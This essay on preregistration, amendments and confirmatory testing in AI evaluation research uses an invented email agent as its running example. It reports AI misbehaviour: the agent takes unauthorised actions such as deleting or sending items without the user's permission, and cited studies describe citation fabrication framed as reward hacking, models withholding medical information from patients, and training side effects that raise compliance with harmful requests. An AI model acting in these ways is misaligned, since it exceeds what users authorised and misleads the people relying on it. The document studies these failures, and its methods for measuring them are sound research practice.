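It also remains hard to predict what else a fix will change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, examples or training to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time in three models, then measured the effect on the other 23. In 237 successful runs, the other traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the target trait, in either direction. Some changes were unwelcome. For example, training models to be more cooperative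 made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The researchers then tried to forecast these side effects. For training on examples, the best predictor was the effect of the same training on other models, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, based only on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35. The side effects of prompting a model to show a trait had a correlation of 0.58 with those of training it to show that trait, so studies of training are a partial guide to what a new prompt might do.

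The email team's paragraph gives a general rule, "ask before acting," which is closer to the advice conversations than to a list of emails the agent should not delete. But the team wrote it after reading failures from one set of scenarios and tested it only on that set, as the single-benchmark teams did. Its effect on new scenarios could be close to the 8 points the team measured, close to zero, or negative on some kinds of task, and these studies don't narrow that range for this paragraph.

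## How should the amendment and the second round be reported?

Researchers who preregister a study often depart from the plan without telling their readers. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their registrations and found at least one deviation in 25 of them. About nine in ten of those 25 studies failed to report at least one deviation, and 36% reported none. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 psychology preregistrations with those in the resulting articles. More than half of the studies had dropped a registered hypothesis, and more than half had added one.

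These omissions are not necessarily dishonest. Authors told Claesen and colleagues that a reviewer had asked for the change, that the plan had contained a typo, or that the detail had seemed too minor to mention. Van den Akker and colleagues found no good evidence that added or altered hypotheses were statistically significant more often than the rest. But readers who do not know about a change cannot judge whether it was minor. Readers of the email team's report need to know what the team changed, what it had already seen, and which of its two numbers to take as the answer to the question it registered.

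### What an amendment record should contain

An amendment record needs six fields.

| Field | What the team writes | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and hash | When it froze the new version, with hashes of the old and new files | Whether the change came before the work it governs, and whether anyone edited it later |
| Change | The old wording and the new wording, in full | How large the change is |
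| Reason | The observation that prompted it | Whether the reason holds up without knowing the result |
| Outcomes seen | Which results existed, and who had seen them | Whether the change could have steered the result |
| Alternatives | How many other versions the team wrote or ran | How much of an improvement may be luck |
| Effect on each hypothesis | Whether each registered hypothesis still has a confirmatory test | Which claims survive |

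The most important field is the one for outcomes seen, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) handles it well. The study used 900 questions and a set of openly available models to examine why language models invent references. Its appendix lists 14 amendments, and the last column gives the evidence that existed when Naboulsi recorded each one. The entry for a correction to the legal questions in May 2026 lists a review of the design, with no model answers yet collected. By the time of a change to the list of models in September, the main result was already known.

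On 15 June, Naboulsi amended the rule for interpreting one comparison, after an exploratory run on a Claude model but before the models in the main study had produced any results on that comparison. The date alone would not have shown this order. A team also needs to name who had seen what, because a colleague who ran the pilot may know things that the person writing the amendment does not. OpenAI's researchers similarly stated that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes before 21 April.

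*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) sorts amendments by the same principle. The study tested whether models take actions they judge to be wrong, and it made 63 amendments across three specifications. Reblitz-Richardson marks only ten as written after the fact. For the main set of scenarios, 11 of the 17 amendments came before any model had produced data. Another four came after some data existed but before the author ran the analysis or collected the data that the amendment covered. The last two came after the relevant results, and for those the paper gives the verdict under both the old rule and the new one.

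Reblitz-Richardson uses the label "before computation" for an analysis planned on data already on disk. The label deserves some caution, because someone who has not run the analysis may still have a fair idea of how it will turn out from seeing other results on the same data. The email team would be in this position if it froze a plan to count how often the agent asked questions in its stored runs, having already read forty of them.

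The reason given for a change should include any facts that count against it. Naboulsi's plan said that a second way of scoring unverifiable citations would become a main analysis if the share of answers lost to them moved steadily in one direction across four stages of training. It did not, going from 2.25% to 2.85%, 2.58% and 2.21%. In the legal questions alone, the share fell steadily from 7.84% to 5.55%, so Naboulsi made it a main analysis anyway. Before fitting the main model, Naboulsi recorded both this reason and the fact that the registered condition had not been met.

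Hashes let outsiders check that the files have not changed since the freeze. When Naboulsi replaced 45 legal questions that were too recent for some models to know about, the original file stayed in the repository with its own hash, so a reader with access to both versions can compare them line by line. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, went further by having the software enforce the freeze. The command that starts an experiment refuses to run unless the protocol file matches the version committed to the repository byte for byte. Departures from the protocol go into an append-only log.

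This prevents silent edits, but it doesn't ensure that the protocol is sound. Otterson tested whether an AI model finds more gaps in software tests when it comes from a different company than the model that wrote them. The first analysis found a huge difference, with p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. A later review found that a limit on output length had been cutting off the wordier model's replies. After Otterson corrected the limit and reran the affected parts, the difference was no longer detectable. The software had enforced the protocol throughout. It also cannot check what the researcher had seen before committing a new version, so the field for outcomes seen still relies on the team's word.

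### Deviation tables and new registrations

Psychologists have developed a standard table for reporting deviations, with a row for each change. Researchers choose the type of change, the reason and the timing from menus, with timing options that range from before data collection to after the results are known. They then quote the original plan, describe what they did instead, and explain how the difference might affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part covers decisions that the plan left open. The email team could use this table almost unchanged, but would need to add the number of alternatives it tried, since prompts are so easy to test.

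A table of deviations works well for changes within one study. When the change creates a new hypothesis, a new registration is clearer, because readers can see one complete plan without piecing it together from the old plan and a list of edits. Reblitz-Richardson published a separate specification for each later phase before that phase began. Otterson registered a second experiment after reviewers found that the first could not separate the effect of the extra tests from luck in the initial ones. Xu and Chen froze four studies one at a time and already knew the earlier results when they froze the later ones.

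The email team should explain in an amendment entry why the system prompt changed between its rounds, and it should register any later test of the paragraph separately.

### An amendment that could not fail

A complete record can still contain a bad rule. Naboulsi compared a prompt asking for at least two citations with one asking for at least three paragraphs, to test whether asking a model for citations makes it invent them or whether any request for a longer answer does the same. The plan included an interpretation for the case where the citation prompt produced more fabrication by at least 5 percentage points, and another for a difference smaller than 5 points either way. It had none for the case where the long-answer prompt produced more by at least 5 points.

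The exploratory run then produced that result. Compared with the bare question, the long-answer prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25 and the citation prompt by only 2.79. Naboulsi drafted an amendment to cover the missing case, but under the draft no result could have counted against the thesis. A positive difference would confirm it, a small one would leave it open until more data arrived, and a negative one would count as evidence of a broader form of the same behaviour.

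Two reviews rejected the draft. In the final version, a difference of −5 points or lower counts as a loss for the claim about citations, and a small difference means the claim is unsupported. Naboulsi also had to specify how to calculate the difference, because two reasonable methods gave −2.0 and −7.0 points on the exploratory data, and those results fall under different rules.

The new rule was never needed. In the main study, the citation prompt increased fabrication by 12.6 points under the registered scoring and by 28.4 under a corrected version. The episode is still worth reporting because it suggests a check for any amendment. The team should write down a result that would count against its claim under the new rule. If it can't, the claim is untestable under that rule.

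The email team could easily write such a rule, for example that a fall in unauthorised actions shows the paragraph works, that no change shows the scenarios were too hard, and that a rise shows the agent has become more open about what it is doing.

### Four labels for results

Each result in the report should carry one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | What the team may claim |
|---|---|---|
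| As registered | The team fixed the hypothesis, data and decision rule in advance and followed them | That the test supported the hypothesis, or that it did not |
| Amended, outcome-blind | The team changed something before any member had seen the outcomes it could affect | The same, with the amendment cited beside the result |
| Exploratory | Outcomes the team had seen helped to shape the hypothesis, the fix or the analysis | That the result suggests a hypothesis for a later test |
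| Descriptive | The team reports a number without a verdict on any hypothesis, for example because the study did not meet a condition for the planned test | What happened in these runs |

The email team's first round is as registered and its second is exploratory. The team can label the second round before the rerun starts, because the label depends on how the team came to write the paragraph, not on how well it works. If the count had stayed at 40, the result would have had the same label and deserved the same space in the report.

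Each hypothesis should have its own label, since one study can contain several kinds of result. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined whether editing models to stop them refusing requests also changed their unrelated decisions. Two original models and versions edited by other people made a total of 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The three hypotheses in the plan each ended up with a different status.

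Fafuła reports the first hypothesis, that the edited models would predict rises more often, as confirmed. The increase was 12.2 points in one family of models and 7.4 in the other. The plan was to combine the five answers to each question before testing. Fafuła instead analysed the individual answers, allowing for correlation within each week, and discloses this as the more conservative choice. It probably is, but when a team replaces a registered method with a better one, reporting both results lets readers check.

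The second hypothesis was that the original models would more often report low confidence, defined as 0.45 or less. Almost no answer from any model fell that low, so Fafuła reports the hypothesis as not confirmed. After seeing the data, Fafuła also tried a threshold of 0.60. In the Gemma family, the share of answers at or below 0.60 rose from 16% to 30% after the editing, the opposite of the prediction. The paper gives both thresholds and labels the later one exploratory.

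The third hypothesis was that the edited models would express less doubt in words. The plan required the researcher to freeze a list of doubt words before the run, but Fafuła did not create the file until afterwards and therefore calls this result exploratory too. The result depended on which words were listed, so anyone who chose the list after seeing the figures could have chosen whether they supported the hypothesis. The edited Gemma model used 0.95 fewer words of explicit uncertainty per 100 words, which fits the prediction. When the list also included concessive words such as "although", the model's total rose by 0.43, which contradicts the prediction.

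A team may also have good reason to think that its pass mark was wrong. Reblitz-Richardson required an agreement score of at least 0.80 in a check on one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model scored 0.688, and 0.766 in a better-matched repeat. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated that even a perfect measurement would average only about 0.74 for this model, because the check involved random sampling. The new pass mark was 90% of that ceiling, or 0.668, and both scores exceed it.

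The argument against the old mark is convincing, but the choice of 90% came after both scores were known. At 95% the mark would have been about 0.705, and the first score would have failed. Reblitz-Richardson reports both the failure at the registered mark and the pass at the revised one, and readers should cite them together.

### When a small deviation costs a study its labels

Xu and Chen's fourth study, in which the team applied its own rules strictly, tested whether an automatic prompt search neglects the rarer answer when the questions it learns from are unbalanced. Before the first replication call, the researchers had promised in their registration, they would commit a list of hashes covering the exact text of every request to the models, so that outsiders could verify that the team had sent the requests it planned.

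The software computed and saved these hashes just before each batch of calls, but nobody committed the lists in advance. Xu and Chen noticed this before the final stage and disclosed it in an addendum as a change that did not affect the requests or the analysis, but they did not record it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pointed out in an independent review that their own rules counted any departure from a registered procedure as a deviation, and that any recorded deviation made every claim in the study descriptive. On 7 November 2026 they accepted this, recorded the lapse as deviation D001 and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same and only the labels changed. The analysis had previously marked 5 of its 12 claims as meeting their criteria.

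Xu and Chen's rule was stricter than necessary. Late hashes weaken the proof that the requests were the planned ones, but they give the researchers no obvious way to steer the results, and the logs still hold every request. Treating late hashes like a hypothesis invented after the results ignores a real difference in the strength of the evidence. But Xu and Chen were right to follow the rule once they had written it. If they had excused this deviation after seeing the results, readers would have had to wonder what else they had excused.

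Other teams can write a graded rule into the plan so that they don't have to choose between a penalty that is too harsh and an exception they grant themselves. The rule might say that a deviation changes the labels of only those hypotheses whose outcomes it could have affected, and that someone outside the team decides which those are.

### How to present the two rounds

The first round is the email team's registered result and should come first in the abstract, the text and the tables, with the second round next to it. The team should not combine the rounds, because the combined failure rate of 16% (64 failures in 400 runs) averages an agent without the paragraph and an agent with it, and neither agent failed at that rate.

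Naboulsi kept an early result visible in a more difficult case. One of the main hypotheses was that training models to be helpful assistants would raise fabrication most where honest answers are hardest to find. The test did not find this pattern. Less than a month later, Naboulsi noticed that the study had run only 12 of the 23 models named in the plan, which cut the chance of detecting the predicted effect from 97.5% to 73%. Before collecting more data, Naboulsi committed to adding three particular models from the original list, stopping there whatever the result, and publishing either outcome. With 15 models, the chance of detection rose to 83%, and the pattern was again absent.

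The paper reports both analyses and presents the 12-model version as the registered one. This matters because Naboulsi decided to extend the study after seeing a disappointing result, and the later analysis contains all the data from the earlier one. If the pattern had appeared the second time, a reader who saw only the larger analysis could not have known to discount it. Naboulsi could at least combine the data, since the question and the prompts had not changed. The email team cannot combine its data because its agent changed.

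Showing both versions is just as important when a correction helps the researcher's case. Naboulsi's registered scoring counted a citation as real whenever an automatic checker reported that it was. A blind manual check found that 8 of 20 such citations were fabricated, far above the 8% error rate at which the plan required action. Before fitting the main model, Naboulsi had a language model judge these citations again wherever a mistake could change an answer's score. This raised the overall fabrication rate from 50.6% to 56.3% and more than doubled the gap between the citation prompt and the long-answer prompt. The abstract gives the gap under both scorings, so readers can see that the conclusion holds under the less favourable scoring and that the size of the gap depends heavily on the correction.

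Separate columns for what the plan said and what the researchers did make this kind of comparison easy. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a study of whether models withhold medical information from patients that they give to doctors, has a table with a row for each hypothesis and columns for the registered test, the test as run, and the deviation. The table shows that the registration excluded pilot data from the analysis, and that 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot.

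The table also shows that one deviation affects a verdict. The plan excluded empty answers, but the analysis gave them the worst possible score. Under the registered rule, five of the six models pass the test for the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). For five of the eight hypotheses, the entry under "as run" is "Identical". This is true of the statistical test, but the use of pilot data, which applies to all eight hypotheses, is listed in a separate row higher up. A reader who looks up a single hypothesis could easily conclude that nothing changed. A fourth column giving each hypothesis's label would prevent this.

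The label should also appear in the abstract, because many readers read only the abstract. Fafuła's abstract labels the findings on wording and length as exploratory in the same sentence that reports them, but it doesn't mention that the registered hypothesis about low confidence failed. Gringras's abstract says that 540 scores came from a pilot, but only the body of the paper says that the registration had ruled this out. Xu and Chen state in their abstract that all the results of their fourth study are descriptive, and they explain why.

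Readers tend to treat a small p-value as proof, despite caveats in the text. The email team's p = 0.03 assumes a planned comparison and two separate random samples, and the team had neither. The simplest solution is to leave the p-value out and give the counts. If a reviewer asks for it, the team should report it with those assumptions and say they do not hold. Xu and Chen dealt with a similar problem by keeping the intervals they had registered for their fourth study but drawing no conclusion from whether an interval included zero.

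### A specimen report

The email team's full report of the change is about a page long. The dates, hashes and details here are invented, like the rest of the example.

**Amendment entry**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and hash | Amendment 1, frozen on 9 November 2026 at 14:10 UTC, before Round 2 began on 10 November. Old system prompt: 7c1e90ab. New system prompt: b2045fd3. |
| Change | Added to the system prompt: "Before you delete, send, move or share anything, check that the user has asked for it. If you are unsure, ask." The scenarios, model version, harness and grader stayed the same. |
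| Reason | In Round 1 the agent took an unauthorised action in 40 of 200 scenarios. In most of these it could have asked the user first. |
| Outcomes seen | All three team members knew the Round 1 count. Two had read the records of all 40 failures. Nobody had run the agent with the new prompt. |
| Alternatives | We wrote one wording and tried no other fix. |
| Effect on each hypothesis | The registered question, how often the original agent oversteps, keeps its Round 1 answer. The new hypothesis, that the paragraph lowers this rate, is exploratory. |

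**Results table**

| | Round 1, original prompt (as registered) | Round 2, with added paragraph (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 200 | The same 200 |
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 40 (20%) | 24 (12%) |
| 95% interval | 15% to 26% | Not given |
| Failures among the 40 scenarios that failed in Round 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Failures among the 160 scenarios that passed in Round 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Crashed or unreadable runs | 0 | 0 |

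The interval for Round 1 treats the 200 scenarios as a sample drawn from a larger set of similar scenarios. The team gives no interval for Round 2 because it wrote the paragraph to suit these 200 scenarios, so they are no longer a fair sample for judging it. The two rows that split the failures show that 16 scenarios failed for the first time in Round 2, which a count of repaired failures alone would leave out.

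**Abstract sentence**

"The agent took an unauthorised action in 40 of 200 preregistered scenarios (20%). We then added an instruction written in response to those failures. In an exploratory rerun of the same scenarios, the agent took an unauthorised action in 24 (12%)."

**Limitations sentence**

"We ran each prompt only once and on different days, so we cannot say how much of the fall the instruction caused. Because we wrote the instruction after reading these failures, we do not know whether the fall would occur in other scenarios. We also did not measure whether the agent still completed the tasks that users had authorised, so we cannot say how the instruction affects its usefulness."

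If the team had tried ten wordings and kept the best, the counts in the results table could be the same. The "Alternatives" entry would then list all ten with their failure counts, and the abstract would say "after we had tried ten instructions and kept the one with the fewest failures".

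## What would confirm the fix?

To confirm that its "ask before acting" paragraph works, the email team has to test it on scenarios that played no part in designing or choosing it. Before seeing any outcomes, the team also has to make every choice that could bias this third round. Most of the work is finding enough suitable scenarios, because running them takes little effort.

### The design of a third round

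The team first freezes the paragraph word for word. If it edits the paragraph after reading failures from the third round, those scenarios become motivating cases too, and the edited version must be tested on another set.

The team then registers the test as a new study. The registration contains the full text of every prompt, the versions of the model, harness and grader, and a hash of the scenario file. In it, the team specifies one main measure, the share of runs with an unauthorised action, and how it will count crashed and unreadable runs. The team also states the decision rule, for example that the paragraph passes if this share is significantly lower with it than without it, at the two-sided 5% level.

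The agent attempts every scenario with three system prompts, in mixed order, and the grader does not know which prompt produced which run. The first is the old system prompt, which is the concurrent control. The second adds the team's 21-word paragraph to it: "Before you delete, send, move or share anything, check that the user has asked for it. If you are unsure, ask." The third instead adds a placebo, a paragraph of the same length with no relevant content, such as "The support team installed the mail, file and calendar tools in this office last spring. All of them use local time."

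Suppose the agent oversteps in 20% of runs with the old prompt, 12% with the paragraph and 13% with the placebo. The team cannot attribute the drop to the instruction to ask, because a remark about local time lowers the rate almost as much. The company can use the comparison with the old prompt to decide whether to adopt the paragraph, while researchers need the comparison with the placebo to learn whether the instruction itself is the reason for the drop. The team should choose one comparison as its main test. If it wants to test both formally, it can halve the significance threshold for each, which requires about a fifth more scenarios.

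An agent that never did anything would pass this test, so the team also needs scenarios in which the user has clearly given permission, and a limit on how far the completion rate may fall. If the agent normally completes 90% of these permitted tasks, the team could reliably detect only a drop of about 15 points or more with 100 scenarios per prompt, so this set cannot be small. The harness also needs a simulated user who answers the agent's questions.

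### Where fresh cases come from

Some fresh cases are much closer to the motivating cases than others. The table starts with the closest.

| Source | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same generator (the team's own templates or scenario-writing prompt) | Whether the improvement was luck, or suited only those 200 scenarios | A shortcut or blind spot in the templates |
| An independent author | Whether the paragraph prevents oversteps that the team did not think of | Differences between invented tasks and real ones |
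| Real usage | Whether the paragraph helps with what users ask, in the proportions in which they ask it | Rare but serious failures |
| Another model | Whether the paragraph still works after a change of model | Whether it works on the current model |

Scenarios from the same generator are easy to produce, and a paragraph that fails on them is not worth testing further. But passing is weak evidence, because the new scenarios may repeat a pattern that the paragraph exploits. A small model, for example, answered all 53 new LiveMath questions of one type by using a shortcut. An independent author is less likely to reproduce such a pattern if the team gives the author only the definition of an unauthorised action and the list of the agent's tools. An author who has read the paragraph or the 40 failures will tend to write scenarios that the paragraph fits.

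Real requests give the best estimate of the benefit to users, and a team can replay them with each prompt, much as OpenAI's researchers replayed real conversations. But failures are usually rarer in ordinary use than in scenarios written to provoke them. If the agent oversteps in 2% of real requests and the paragraph prevents two-fifths of those failures, the team needs about 3,860 requests per prompt to detect the change. Real requests also contain private information.

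The team can run any of these cases on another model, so changing the model is a separate choice. For its main test, the email team should use scenarios from an independent author, because they match its claim about office tasks in general and it can get them before it releases the agent.

### How many scenarios the team needs

For each prompt, the number of scenarios is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

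Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the paragraph. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 12%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1056 = 0.2656. Dividing by 0.08² gives 41.5, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 326 scenarios per prompt.

If the true fall is half as large, from 20% to 16%, the bracket barely changes but the divisor shrinks to a quarter of its size, so n rises to about 1,444. The last column of the table gives the chance of success for a team that wrongly plans for a fall of 8 points.

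| True fall in the failure rate | Scenarios per prompt for 80% power | Power with only 326 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 12% | 326 | 80% |
| 20% to 14% | 611 | 53% |
| 20% to 16% | 1,444 | 26% |
| 20% to 18% | 6,036 | 9% |

The team should not plan for the full 8 points it saw in the second round. It is testing the paragraph further only because the paragraph did well there, so 8 points is probably an overestimate.

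A rough correction uses the formula that Hu and Tang applied to winning prompts, in which the real share of an observed gain is s²/(s² + e²). Suppose the team believes that the true effects of instructions like this one are spread around zero with a standard deviation (s) of 4 points. The noise (e) in the difference between its two rounds was about 3.7 points, so the real share is 16/(16 + 13.7), or 54%, and the expected effect is 4.3 points. This corrects only for luck. The team also wrote the paragraph to suit those 200 scenarios, so the effect on other scenarios may be smaller still.

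Vaccaro cites a similar figure from psychology, where a 2015 project had many laboratories repeat published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half the original size. Halving the estimate is therefore a sensible default. Alternatively, the team can plan for the smallest fall that would make the paragraph worth adopting, which does not depend on the second round.

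Writing 1,444 scenarios would be a lot of work, but the team can reduce the number by running each scenario several times. The formula assumes one run per scenario and ignores that each prompt is tested on the same scenarios. With the spread of failure rates assumed earlier, and if the paragraph removes the same fraction of failures in every scenario, running each prompt five times on each of about 250 scenarios would give 80% power to detect the fall from 20% to 16%. If the paragraph helps with only some kinds of task, the team needs more scenarios, because extra runs add no new kinds of task.

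### A study that explored first and confirmed afterwards

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed most of this design in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, although they were studying why agents fail, not testing a safety fix. In their main task, an agent has to find a piece of information in a simulated computer network, carry out several other steps, and then use the information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 5 of 15 early runs, and in nine of the ten failures it never found the information. The researchers read the records, formed a theory about the failures, and wrote a short hint to correct the problem.

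They first tried the hint in 15 exploratory runs, testing five versions of the task under three conditions. Each version was generated from a different number, called a seed. The agent received the hint in the rescue condition, a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content in the placebo condition, and no message in the baseline condition. It found the information in 5 of 5 rescue runs, 4 of 5 placebo runs and 2 of 5 baseline runs.

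The researchers used these runs to finalise the hint and plan the sample size, but excluded them from the final analysis. They froze the messages, the order of the runs and the analysis, then ran 92 new seeds under all three conditions, 276 runs in total. The messages always arrived after the agent's second completed command, so the timing did not depend on how well a run was going. The main comparison was between rescue and placebo.

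| Runs in which the agent found the information | Exploratory, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Confirmatory, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Confirmatory, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 5 of 5 | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| With the placebo | 4 of 5 | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Seeds where only the hint run succeeded | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| Seeds where only the placebo run succeeded | 0 | 3 | 19 |

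For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint clearly worked. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the seeds where the two conditions gave different results. If the hint made no difference, each of these 32 seeds would be equally likely to favour either condition, and a split as uneven as 29 to 3 would occur fewer than three times in a million.

The exploratory runs were a poor guide to the sizes of the effects. In those runs the hint beat the baseline by 60 points, but in the larger study the gap was about 23 points. The placebo also appeared to help at first, but in the larger study the agent found the information slightly less often with it (64.7%) than with no message (72.9%).

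A software fault ended seven runs early, five of them in the placebo condition. The original plan did not cover this case, so before looking at any outcomes, the researchers recorded a rule excluding such runs. The conclusion held whether they assumed that all five lost placebo runs would have succeeded or that all five would have failed.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the study on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same seeds, messages and analysis. This time the hint did harm, as the model nearly always found the information with the placebo but found it about 20 percentage points less often with the hint. The newer model also completed the whole task in only 36% of the runs in which it found the information, compared with 98% for the older model. The researchers did not establish why.

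The new seeds came from the same generator, so the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that the hint's benefit on this one task was not luck, but not that the hint would help with other tasks. Similarly, if the email team's paragraph passes a third round, that will confirm it only for the model and kind of scenarios tested.

### Registering the test before the model exists

A team that expects to change models can test the fix on the new model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers finalise their method on current models, register it, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model that appears afterwards.

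To find out how well this works, the researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers assumed none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, the model read pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers then imitated a dishonest analyst by trying 11 configurations that differed in wording, examples, randomness settings and the number of items per request. They counted a configuration as producing a spurious finding if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

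They registered the plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days later. Seven of the 22 combinations of task and configuration had given a spurious finding on GPT-5.4, the most recent earlier model, and six of those findings did not carry over to Grok 4.20. The registration had not listed GPT-5.4 among the earlier models because OpenAI had released it only shortly before. None of the five spurious findings on GPT-5.3 Chat, the model before GPT-5.4, carried over to Grok 4.20.

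Across all 20 models in the study, 17 of 23 spurious findings about reviews and 32 of 44 about diaries failed to carry over to the next model. Many of the diary findings were probably due to chance. A fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a chance finding would disappear on a retest about 69% of the time, close to the 73% observed. This does not count against the method, since a retest is supposed to remove chance findings. The researchers also added real effects to the diary data, and the next model detected these about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

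Waiting for a new model is not enough without registration. Four of the six models that appeared after the registration gave a spurious finding in at least one configuration, so an analyst who could search again would often have found one. Registration also protects less when researchers stay with one provider. In tests restricted to one company's models, between half and all of the spurious findings failed to carry over, but some of those groups were very small.

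The email team could register that it will test the paragraph on the next general-purpose model from its provider, and state what share of unreadable runs would disqualify that model. The rule should be clear enough for someone outside the team to tell which model qualifies. In the study's sample, the median wait for a new model from any of four providers was about ten days, though a team tied to one provider would wait longer. A failure on the new model would not show that the paragraph is useless on the old one, as the reversed hint in Shao and colleagues' study illustrates. But if the company is about to switch models, it needs to know whether the paragraph works on the new one.

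### What to do when fresh cases are scarce

Fresh test data can be hard to get, because some scenarios take a lot of work to write and some kinds of real incident are rare. The simplest remedy is to set aside some of the scenarios before the pilot and have a colleague keep them where nobody else can read them. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the team can then explore the remaining scenarios as informally as it likes, and ordinary statistical tests remain valid on the ones set aside.

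Splitting the scenarios makes both parts smaller. If the email team had sealed 100 of its 200 scenarios, it would have had only about a 34% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 12% with one run per prompt on those 100. The team should also divide its scenarios by template, so that variants of the same scenario do not end up in both parts.

A team with too few cases to split can instead split repeated runs of each case. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studies how to choose a repair for an agent that has failed a task. A repair replaces one action in the failed run, and the agent continues from there. Liao and Liang had the agent continue ten times from each candidate repair. They used five of those runs to choose the best repair and the other five to estimate how much it helped, then averaged the results over 50 random splits. Because the runs used for the estimate played no part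 in the choice, luck in the choice did not inflate the estimate.

The email team could use this method to choose among ten wordings, with five runs per scenario to pick a winner and five more to measure it. This removes only the bias from picking a wording that did well through random variation between runs. The second five runs use the same scenarios, so the results still favour a wording that suits those scenarios.

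Liao and Liang also found that teams should choose a fix using the model that will run it. On the ALFWorld household tasks, they used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to choose repairs for Qwen2.5-7B. Those repairs raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 points less than repairs chosen using its own runs. When they used a retrained version of the 7B model to choose, the loss was 55 to 60 points.

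Another of their results shows why a control is necessary. On customer-service tasks, 48% of the repairs that had seemed to help an agent no longer helped a retrained version of it. But 50% of the repairs failed in the same way when the researchers compared two halves of the original agent's runs, so the failures can't simply be attributed to retraining.

Selective inference is an option when the team has already used all its data to choose a winner. It adjusts the winner's confidence interval to account for its having been chosen as the best. Suppose the best of ten wordings has 24 failures, and the random error in each count has a standard deviation of 5.2 failures, as in the earlier example. An ordinary 95% interval for the expected count runs from 14 to 34. If the runner-up had 40 failures, the corrected interval is almost the same, 14 to 35. But if the runner-up had 26 failures, luck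 could easily have decided the winner, and the corrected interval runs from about 15 to 74, which is too wide to be useful.

The method also requires an exact description of how the choice was made, such as "We kept the wording with the fewest failures." The email team read 40 records and wrote a paragraph that seemed sensible, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that a correction of this kind is unlikely to suit such informal choices. Like dividing the runs, the method also provides no evidence about other scenarios.

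### Reusing a held-out set

A team with a held-out set will be tempted to use it more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using random data. They generated 10,000 cases for exploration and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels of new cases better than chance. An analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule was right on over 63% of the held-out cases, because the analyst had already used those cases to choose the attributes.

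Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the team and the held-out set and reveals as little about it as possible. For the email team it would work like this:

1. The team sets a threshold T, a noise level σ, and a budget, which is the number of times the algorithm may reveal that the two sets disagree. The algorithm adds random noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. The team asks for the failure rate of a particular wording. If the budget has run out, the algorithm gives no answer.
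3. Otherwise, the algorithm works out the failure rate on the open set and on the held-out set. It compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold, after adding new noise of scale 4σ to the threshold.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the rate from the open set. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the held-out rate with noise of scale σ added, takes one from the budget, and draws new noise for T.

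The noise limits how much any single held-out case affects the answers, so the team cannot gradually tailor its wordings to those cases. In the experiment with random data, a version of the algorithm with T = 0.04 prevented the false result.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers are reliable, but only for very large samples. Suppose the team asks about ten wordings, with a budget of one disagreement, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 points of the truth. Their theorem requires about a million held-out cases. If the team had fixed all ten wordings before opening the held-out set, a standard bound would require about 300 cases.

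The authors say that the constants in the theorem are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 cases. That is far more than the email team has, and an error of 10 points is larger than the effect the team is looking for. The theorem also assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one population, but scenarios written from shared templates are not independent. The open set would also contain the motivating cases, where the paragraph looks better than it should. Results on the two sets would therefore tend to differ, and each difference would use up some of the budget. For a team with a few hundred scenarios, it is better to choose one wording and open the held-out set once.

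### Is registration worth it when a run costs a dollar?

Horton and colleagues object that registration suits only experiments that are expensive to run, and this objection could apply to fixes too. Any reader who doubts the email team's result can test the paragraph independently, which would be more convincing than a registration's time stamp.

Vaccaro thinks the low cost of AI experiments makes registering them more necessary, and compares them with reviews that combine the results of published studies. Researchers can reanalyse the same studies endlessly at almost no cost, but medical researchers still widely endorse registering these reviews because the results depend so much on which studies and outcomes the reviewers include.

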